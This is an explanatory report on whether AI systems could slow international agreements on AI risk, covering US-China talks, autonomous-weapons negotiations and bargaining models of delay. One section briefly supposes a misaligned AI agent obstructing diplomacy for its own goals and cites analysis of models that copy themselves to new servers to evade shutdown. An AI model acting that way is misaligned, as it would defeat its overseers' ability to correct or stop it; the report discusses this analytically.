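# Whether AI systems could slow international agreements on AI risk

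## What an international agreement on AI involves and what it means to slow one

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between states about how they build, use or monitor AI systems. The term covers binding treaties, political declarations and shared warning channels. States have made few such agreements, and progress towards stricter ones is slow. AI systems might slow it further, either as tools of governments and companies or by acting on their own.

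AI systems could probably slow international agreements on AI risk, mostly by adding to existing causes of delay. Some states and firms gain from waiting, and AI gives them easier ways to stall. It can also make the facts that negotiators rely on less clear. The idea that an AI system would obstruct an agreement for its own ends has less support. Nobody appears to have measured any of these effects in a real negotiation. AI can also frighten governments into moving faster.

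### From recognising a risk to checking compliance

Before negotiating a text, governments have to accept that a risk exists and that they share it. In a declaration at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged dangers from the misuse of advanced AI and from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of five security arrangements, treats that declaration as an early step. Doubt about the evidence is most damaging at this stage, because a government that does not believe in a danger has no reason to take on the burden of addressing it.

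Somebody then has to put the matter on an agenda, and a forum has to take it up. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, traces this process at the United Nations. The UN's telecommunications agency held the first AI for Good summit in 2017. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, adopted non-binding recommendations on AI ethics four years later, in 2021.

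Negotiators then bargain over wording, and disagreements about definitions alone can delay them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes progress on autonomous weapons as halting at best, particularly because of debates over what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" and as "meaningful human control".

Most binding treaties need domestic approval after they are signed, which in the United States means a two-thirds vote of the Senate. They enter into force only once the required parties have completed that step. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, in 1991, but it did not enter into force until 1994. START II, its intended successor, never entered into force. Political declarations usually require neither domestic approval nor entry into force, which is one reason governments like them.

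Compliance checks continue for as long as the agreement is in force. Russia halted inspections under New START, a later treaty in the same series, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. A government that expects the checks to fail will also hesitate to sign an agreement.

Delays can arise at every stage, but they do not always lengthen the whole process. If one stage has to wait for another, time lost at either delays the agreement. When stages run in parallel, the slowest one determines how long they take together, so losing three months over definitions does not delay the agreement if the inspectors' methods need another year anyway.

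### Three routes to delay

A government or company that benefits from delaying an agreement can use AI as a tool to write propaganda, sharpen its lobbying or forge evidence to disrupt the talks. In such cases people are the ones who want the delay, and AI makes their campaigns cheaper and helps them reach more people. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, expects AI companies to lobby against limits and warns that they may use their own systems to sway public opinion. He cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting its critics.

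AI agents, systems that take actions with software tools over many steps, could also obstruct an agreement without being told to. A misaligned agent might do so because limits on AI would hinder its goals. Barnett considers future models that copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. But he treats them as a problem for enforcement, and evading a shutdown is very different from interfering with diplomacy.

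In the remaining route, AI can slow an agreement unintentionally by changing what states stand to lose or what they are able to know. Barnett argues that as economies and armed forces come to depend on AI, the most visible losses from restraint grow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal article on the AI race, finds that every major player professes support for responsible AI while the race framing leaves concrete constraints "deferred, diluted, or displaced". That framing is a human idea about AI, though, and it can have this effect without the systems themselves doing anything. If every effect of this kind counts, AI slows nearly every agreement about itself almost by definition, so it helps to specify which change in stakes or information is supposed to cause the delay.

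### Delay compared with what

Delay here means the extra time an agreement takes, or the added chance that it never comes, compared with the same negotiation without the AI influence in question. Slow talks are no evidence of AI interference, since the START negotiations took years without any AI influence.

The second half of that definition matters because some negotiations never end in a deal, which leaves no date to compare. One can compare probabilities instead. Let F₀(t) be the probability that states conclude the agreement by date t without the influence, and F₁(t) the probability with it. The loss at that date is F₀(t) − F₁(t). If an influence campaign cut the chance of a deal by 2030 from 40 to 30 per cent (invented figures), the loss would be ten percentage points, even if the deal eventually failed for other reasons. A negative result would mean that AI had made an agreement by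 that date more likely.

Nobody can observe the same negotiation both with and without AI's influence, and simple comparisons between negotiations are misleading. A government that wants to wait is more likely to use AI tools for stalling, but also more likely to stall without them. Anyone who compared talks with and without AI-driven campaigns would therefore wrongly attribute some of that government's reluctance to AI. The comparison is even harder when AI changes the stakes of the talks. Without AI there would be nothing to negotiate, so the comparison has to remove one influence, such as a sudden military dependence on AI, and leave the technology in place.

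### From a warning line to a halt

International agreements on AI vary widely in what they require. One of the least demanding is an incident channel, a direct line through which governments warn each other of a serious AI event. In September, Stan (2026) reported on one between the US and China in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that even this channel would need information that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently supply, and that US bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress.

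Proposals in the middle of the range would limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, without stopping it permanently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals and recommends a conditional safety treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when states should raise a cap on the computing power used to train a model. He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap, and states can withdraw with four months' notice. None of the past treaties he surveyed sets out criteria for ending the whole agreement, so negotiators would have little precedent for these criteria and would have to bargain over them too.

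The most demanding text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a full draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Its 15 articles would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations used to train a model, and require supervision of runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100-class AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Authorities would register clusters of over 10,000 such chips on the first day, over 1,000 by day 10, over 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters in about two years.

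Nearly every part of this scheme requires someone's consent. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body that runs the system day to day. Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve each supervised training run in writing. The Council must also agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so either founding member could block a search of its own territory. Many technical details are left to annexes that states would still have to negotiate. One shortcut lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately where inaction would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

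Demanding agreements need more consents, which gives opponents more points to obstruct. Suppose each consent has a 95 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. Three consents would all succeed about 86 per cent of the time, but twenty would all succeed only about 36 per cent of the time. An opponent would have twenty places to lower the odds, even if only slightly. Real consents are not independent, because negotiators trade one point for another and alarm shifts many consents at once. Finke assumes that states with a stronger belief in the danger would worry less about sovereignty, and governments willing to negotiate a halt would presumably hold that belief. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. They propose reaching it in six stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two heads of state and introducing binding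 limits only at stage four.

### Treaty time and AI time

Security agreements have tended to take years or decades. START I took about twelve years, nine of them in intermittent talks and three between signing and entry into force. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, counts 26 years between the emergence of nuclear weapons in 1942 and their control in 1968, the year of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For chemical weapons it counts from 1925 to 1993, though 1925 is the year of an earlier ban on using them, and the resulting convention entered into force only in 1997. Negotiations were not continuous during these periods.

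Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even the low estimate poses a problem for the draft agreement, under which supervision begins at 10²² FLOP. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after about four years at the slow rate, or about fourteen months at the fast one. Over nine years, the length of the START talks, the slow rate compounds to a factor of nearly 20,000. The estimates are too far apart for forecasting, and the draft would restrict the research behind this trend, but nothing restricts that research until states sign.

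The balance between the parties can also shift. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, and nine years is about fifteen times that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what happens when two rivals agree to stop advancing. The stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats could close the same capability gap in less time, and the leader would have less time to notice and respond. The same agreement can therefore achieve less if states sign it later.

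### Whether delay is bad

Barnett argues that a late agreement may be useless because some developments cannot be undone. He thinks states could reverse company influence and a refusal to accept inspections, but that training a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse, because its developer could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. On this view, a campaign that delayed talks for two years and then collapsed could still determine the outcome if somebody trained such a model in the meantime. Scher and colleagues likewise think that their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could deteriorate if they delayed. Some politicians also consider the matter urgent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants Congress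 to ban superintelligence, as writing that "it can't wait until 2027".

Much of the written case for urgency comes from one institute, MIRI, and Barnett co-wrote the draft agreement. MIRI thinks the present course is likely to lead to human extinction, and a reader who doubts this has less reason to rush.

President Trump rejects both the aim of an international agreement and the hurry to reach one. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he calls AI almost completely good. Restrictions do have costs. The halt list's own drafters name lost benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors and some scope for authoritarian abuse. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider two ways states might manage without a broad agreement, and reject both as far too dangerous.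 In one, regulation is light and economic gains come quickly. In the other, states slow each other down by threatening sabotage, which takes little cooperation.

Haste can weaken an agreement even when every party wants it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. States that drop inspections to sign an AI agreement sooner may face a similar problem. The European Union took three years to adopt its AI Act, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites the hurried additions on generative AI as evidence that it is hard to legislate deliberately for an accelerating technology. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a "deliberate, measured approach" to military AI but also complains that weapons development is moving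 faster than safety research, so one argument can include both concerns. "Delay" is therefore used neutrally here to describe an effect on timing or probability, and whether the lost time does harm depends on the agreement.

### An untested claim

No study appears to have tested the whole claim that influence from AI systems delays an agreement. Researchers in separate fields study parts of it. Political scientists model bargaining and ratification, experimenters measure how far AI can change minds, and AI safety researchers examine whether agents resist control. Barnett's analysis comes closest to joining these parts, since it treats company influence, AI persuasion, autonomous models and dependence on AI together as threats to future restraint. It draws on earlier research and includes no new test. A direct test would be hard to design because there are few AI negotiations to compare and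 delegations seldom reveal why talks stalled.

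## Why the main states disagree about AI rules, and who gains from waiting

Governments disagree about AI rules largely because they would gain and lose different things by signing early. The United States is ahead and does not want to bind itself, China does not want outsiders inspecting its systems, and many other states care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. These differences have held up talks for years and would do so even if nobody used AI to influence a negotiation.

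### What each party gains and loses by waiting

The United States has the clearest reason to wait. Its companies lead in AI, so a cap on the most capable models would restrict them first. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that the US government has no incentive to restrain these companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. Many officials also believe the first country to build the most capable AI will win everything. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington told the Los Angeles Times that formal talks with China on AI governance had almost no support among US policymakers.

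American regulation cannot fully replace an international agreement because it does not reach Chinese developers. The White House has accused Chinese actors of large-scale distillation (training a cheaper model on the output of a stronger one) and of stripping out safeguards in the process. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He proposes that American companies stay ahead, which may work for a while but leaves the Chinese models in use.

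Whether China gains from waiting depends on whether it is catching up. A cap agreed today would hold its companies in second place, while more time would let them build their own chips. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claim that Washington wanted talks because it fears losing the race, and that further restrictions will make China more self-sufficient. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, says the heads of Chinese laboratories complain of too little computing power, and some doubt they will ever catch up. If the laboratory heads are right, an early cap would suit China better than a late one. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. His view conflicts with that of the Chinese commentators, but each gives its own side a reason to wait.

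Chatham House concludes that enforceable terms are currently politically unacceptable to both powers. The United States lacks an incentive to accept them, as already described. China objects to verification, meaning checks that other parties are keeping an agreement, because it cannot accept third-party access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to training processes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would give American and Chinese inspectors a say over large training runs, faces both objections. Chatham House may overstate how fixed these objections are. Washington could change its mind if it decided that domestic law offered too little protection, and Beijing might tolerate checks on chips that kept the weights secret. Still, the conclusion fits the past two years, in which the two governments have agreed to talk and to state principles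 but have accepted no outside inspection of their AI companies.

Middle powers, which have influence but smaller AI industries than the United States and China, worry about losing access to the technology. Chatham House thinks this has made them less willing to adopt strict rules. Britain promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment, while France and Germany lobbied to weaken the requirements for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. Waiting also has risks for middle powers. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's Tribune, warns that Washington and Beijing could decide between themselves what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" and then present the result to everyone else.

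Poorer states mostly depend on the United States or China for AI, and they prioritize access to computing power and data over making their own rules. They can benefit while the two countries compete for partners. China announced AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A government that has just joined such a partnership has little reason to demand inspections of its supplier. India has argued for years that governance must not be used to preserve the gap between those who have advanced AI and those who do not.

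The companies that own the models have commercial reasons to resist disclosure, limits on capability and outside checks, and regulators rely heavily on what developers choose to report. By Chatham House's figures, the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act, and the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. But the companies do not all want the same thing. In September 2026 OpenAI urged the United States to lead work on global standards and warned that a fragmented system might otherwise take hold around it, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. A leading company could well do better under one set of rules shaped by its home government than under dozens of national ones.

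| Party | What it gains by waiting | What it loses by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Its companies keep their lead without outside limits | Rival models improve beyond the reach of US law |
| China | Time to build its own chips, and no foreign inspectors | Ground to the leader, if its companies stay short of computing power |
| Middle powers | Good relations with their suppliers of AI | A say in definitions that the two leaders may settle alone |
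| Poorer states | Access to technology and competing offers of partnership | Influence over the rules for systems they import |
| AI companies | Fewer duties to disclose and no caps on training | A single standard in place of many national ones |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and sent delegations to Geneva the following year. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. It quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The witnesses the newspaper names are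 all American. A Chinese negotiator might reply that chips were the real subject because the export controls already limited China's AI.

The two governments nevertheless agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement placed no limits on either country's AI companies. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it did not seem particularly interested. About eighteen months later, alarm over Claude Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, helped to revive the idea of an emergency channel. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned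 for the autumn as the first of their kind under this administration.

Other governments tried to set a broader agenda before those talks produced anything. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a political declaration with 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Union. They want companies to run mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would share reports of serious incidents and help every region get scientific expertise. In the text quoted by Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the signatories also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

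The United States and China, whose companies matter most, did not sign the Call. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing at the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. Most of its signatories have few frontier developers of their own, so they gave up little by signing.

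Xi visited Washington later that week. The White House then announced a channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Beijing's statement called the same forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The different names do little harm by themselves, but they show that the two governments could not, or did not try to, publish one text even for an arrangement that required little of them. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

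By the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the channel had made little visible progress. The two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for reporting incidents, but its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US had announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump restated his opposition to global regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city. He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the US back against China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

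Bessent announced the main AI result on 20 November. He first said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, then spoke of "major" military operations, which is a much narrower promise. Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, but China's published account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, which may be why they could reach it.

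Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). The summit is unlikely to produce wider AI rules. In July, sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) said that the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda.

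### How one word held up the autonomous-weapons talks

States have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that their 2021 review conference ended without a conclusive agreement after eight years of talks.

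A group of government experts then worked on the subject for three more years and finished in September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) called its final report significantly watered down. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Both countries have military reasons to avoid such rules. Trump vows in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

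Most governments wanted to go further. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says that on 22 October a group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027 and a draft protocol (an additional treaty under the convention) by that year's annual meeting. The same month, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

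The next CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. The most detailed account of the drafting is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Løvold, who campaigns for a treaty. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had put every operative part of it in square brackets, which usually mark disputed wording, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".

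Supporters kept conceding through Friday night. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

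States now have two years to develop an instrument and decide what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. However, the draft may come a year later than under the 50 states' plan, and it may not be legally binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

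Accounts differ on who is to blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted in the Guardian, as reported by RBC-Ukraine, accused the Russian delegation of deliberately stalling but said the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States had also suggested taking five years over the mandate, and it did not commit to a binding treaty in the same week that Bessent praised the promise made in Shenzhen to keep humans involved.

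### Delay without manipulation

Long delays occur even without AI manipulation. Russia could stop the Geneva mandate because the rules allowed it, and the US–China dialogue lapsed because a new administration in Washington had other priorities.

Manipulating one state can also make less difference when another is likely to veto the agreement anyway. Suppose an agreement needs the consent of two states that decide independently. If the first has a 90 per cent chance of refusing and the second a 50 per cent chance, the agreement has a 5 per cent chance of success. A campaign that raises the second state's chance of refusing to 60 per cent lowers the chance of success to 4 per cent. If the first state had only a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the same campaign would lower the chance of success from 45 to 36 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that manipulation does most damage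 when an agreement is otherwise likely.

### Whether interests explain nearly everything

A sceptic could say that national interests, rather than AI influence, explain nearly all of this record. The United States leads in AI and opposes global rules, while China, in second place, complains about chip restrictions. States with few frontier developers sign declarations that place few burdens on them. When the United States and China do agree, they choose subjects that do not restrict their companies. RBC-Ukraine lists China among the states open to a protocol on autonomous weapons, but that could also fit its interests. If China expected Russia to block a protocol, it could support one without expecting to be bound by it.

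This account predicts states' broad positions well, but it is worse at predicting when they change. America led in AI both in early 2025, when the administration showed little interest in talks, and in May 2026, when it was exploring an emergency channel. Officials' beliefs about the danger had changed. A sceptic can fairly answer that Mythos was a real development that also changed America's interests. The episode shows that governments respond to evidence, but it doesn't show that a propaganda campaign could move them.

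Whether a government signs an agreement depends on its beliefs as well as its interests. Suppose it thinks a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause it a loss of *L*. An agreement would cut that probability by a share *r* if the rival complied, which the government thinks has probability *q*, but signing would itself cause a loss of *C*. The government gains from signing when *q* × *r* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. As an invented example, let *L* be 1,000, *C* be 10 and *r* be one half. A government that trusts its rival completely should sign if it puts the probability of catastrophe above 2 per cent. If it thinks the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply, that threshold rises to 4 per cent. A government that puts the probability at 3 per cent would sign in the first case and refuse in the second, although its interests are the same in both.

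Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans has said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. The article also reports that the United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other side does, so trust would make no difference, and neither would a campaign to spread distrust. The article describes a milder problem, in which governments fear that a less conscientious enemy will exploit their restraint. Such a government might accept limits if it believed the enemy would too, and false information could destroy that belief.

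### Divisions that an outsider could widen

Washington and Beijing suspect each other's motives, and neither can easily prove the other's suspicions false. This is probably the easiest division to widen. Chinese officials already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold their country back, and the chip restrictions announced before Shenzhen gave them another reason to. A third state that disliked the dialogue would only have to misrepresent why a real event had happened. It could increase American suspicion just as easily. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese technology policy, said that people in the US AI community struggle to believe that China is mainly interested in practical applications, and wonder whether it has a programme for human-level AI "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

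Doubt about whether humans could lose control of AI is another likely target for anyone trying to delay an agreement. In 2024 the Chinese delegation treated the danger as theoretical, but Remler says many Chinese technologists were later impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". If officials in Beijing are now taking the danger more seriously, someone could try to reverse that by claiming that each new incident was exaggerated or staged.

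Anyone trying to delay an agreement could also target governments without a settled position. India and Japan have not joined the Call for Control, though either still might. Reports conflict over France and Germany's position in the weapons talks. Bot Mutiny lists both among the 50 states that wanted a strict negotiating mandate, while RBC-Ukraine places them with those that preferred a non-binding deal. Both accounts draw on the Guardian, so one may be wrong, but the two governments may also have been less committed than the October statement suggested. The obvious argument to make to poorer states is that safety rules would permanently exclude them from AI. It would be hard to dismiss, because India and the signatories of the Call have raised a similar concern.

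An outsider trying to delay an agreement would gain much less from exploiting Trump's opposition to global regulation or China's refusal to open its models. Both governments already reject enforceable terms, so a campaign to harden their positions would delay an agreement only if those positions had begun to soften.

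## How bargaining models explain delay

Political scientists and economists use simple bargaining models to study why states take so long to agree to things that would benefit them all. Applied to AI, these models suggest that a small change in a government's beliefs can delay agreement by months or years, but that many changes in belief would make no difference. Nobody knows how governments value the outcomes, so the payoffs in the models are only illustrative.

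### How much trust a state needs

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. A state's payoff is a number for how good it considers the outcome. The payoff is R if both restrain, T if the state races alone, P if both race, and S if it restrains alone. In game theory, these letters stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff.

Let *q* be the probability, in one state's opinion, that the other will restrain. Restraining then has an expected payoff of *q*R + (1 − *q*)S, and racing has an expected payoff of *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. If R exceeds T and P exceeds S, restraint is the better choice when

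*q* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

A state loses P − S by restraining while its rival races, and gains R − T by restraining when its rival does too. With R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, the state needs to be at least 67 per cent confident that its rival will restrain before it does so itself. If T, the payoff from racing while the rival restrains, rises to 9, the state needs to be 80 per cent confident. A government that is 70 per cent confident would therefore restrain in the first case and race in the second, even though its rival's behaviour has not changed.

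A campaign against an agreement could therefore work without mentioning the rival. It could raise T by persuading officials that winning the race would be safe and profitable, or raise P by playing down the danger of both states racing. If P rises from 4 to 6 while T stays at 8, the state needs to be 75 per cent confident that the rival will comply. False reports that the rival is cheating would work more directly, by lowering *q*.

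The formula doesn't include time, but assuming a rate at which confidence grows gives the delay in months. If a government starts out 50 per cent confident and gains one percentage point a month as the two states exchange information, it reaches 67 per cent after about 17 months and 80 per cent after 30. Raising T from 8 to 9 therefore delays agreement by about 13 months. If confidence stopped growing at 75 per cent, the states would never reach agreement with T at 9.

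The formula does not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, in which T exceeds R and trust makes no difference.

Whether AI influence could cause delay in this way depends on what kind of game the states are playing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The paper starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a state that was losing would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. The winner would also have a system more powerful than any army, which would be disastrous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed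 under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower elected institutions. The paper concludes that a state would be worse off racing while its rival held back than if both held back.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for showing restraint alone. The printed table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear. Under the formula, these payoffs mean a state would need to be only 11 per cent confident that its rival would also show restraint. This fits their conclusion that even very imperfect verification could make an agreement possible.

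*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race, but its payoffs lead to a much less hopeful result. They are 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone. Here R − T is zero, so a state would restrain only if it were certain that its rival would too. The slightest doubt would therefore be enough to prevent restraint, whereas if Katzke and Futerman are right, a campaign would have to destroy nearly all confidence between the two states.

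Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of the technology. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead. It would hold back if it put the chance that China will build superintelligence below 10 per cent, so a false report that raised its estimate from 5 to 20 per cent could reverse the decision.

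### Waiting for the other side to give in

The trust game assumes that states already know what an agreement would require. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that this leaves out most of the negotiation. States can write almost any arms, trade or environmental agreement in many ways, and they prefer different versions. In his model, two states first bargain over which version to adopt and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to comply with it. Because this game repeats, each state can punish cheating by ceasing to comply, which makes cooperation possible.

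Fearon models the bargaining phase as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out despite the losses from delay, hoping the other will give in first. One state might want inspectors inside data centres while the other would accept only checks on chip purchases. Both prefer either version to no agreement, but neither wants to concede.

In a simple model with equal sides and no discounting of the future, let *v* be the extra value to each side of getting its preferred agreement, and *c* the amount each side loses for every month without an agreement. A side that holds out for another month loses *c*, but gains *v* if the other side gives in during that month. Each side is indifferent between waiting and conceding when its rival gives in at a rate of *c*/*v* a month. Either side can end the contest, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*v* a month, and the expected delay is *v*/(2*c*) months. With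 *v* = 24 and *c* = 1, the expected delay is 12 months, and it rises to 24 months if *v* doubles or *c* halves.

The expected delay depends on the monthly loss from waiting, *c*, that each government perceives. Suppose an agreement would remove a monthly risk of one in 1,000 of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000, so that *c* is 1. If both governments come to think the risk is only one in 2,000, *c* falls to 0.5 and the expected delay rises by a year. If the original estimate was right, the real risk is still one in 1,000 a month, and the extra year carries about a 1.2 per cent chance of the disaster.

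A campaign could also raise *v* by exaggerating how much a country would suffer under its rival's version of the agreement. In this model, convincing both governments that the wording matters twice as much causes the same delay as convincing them that the danger is half as great.

Fearon's own formula allows for discounting, meaning that states care less about later benefits than about immediate ones. In his notation, *x* and *y* are one state's yearly payoffs from its preferred deal and from the other deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and *r* is the discount rate. If the dispute does not end at once, the expected delay in years is

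(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

In his example, *x* is 1, *y* is 0, both costs are 5 and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected delay is one year, and the states reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If both perceived costs fell to 2.5, the formula would give an expected delay of two years and a 39 per cent chance of agreement within a year. These are the longest expected delays the model allows, since in its other solutions one side may concede immediately.

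The delay also grows as *r* falls, so states that care more about the future can take longer to agree. It makes sense for them to hold out for better terms because they expect to live with them for longer. The first binding limits on AI could set the pattern for decades, so a government might resist an unfavourable definition that it would tolerate in a two-year arrangement.

### When only one side changes its mind

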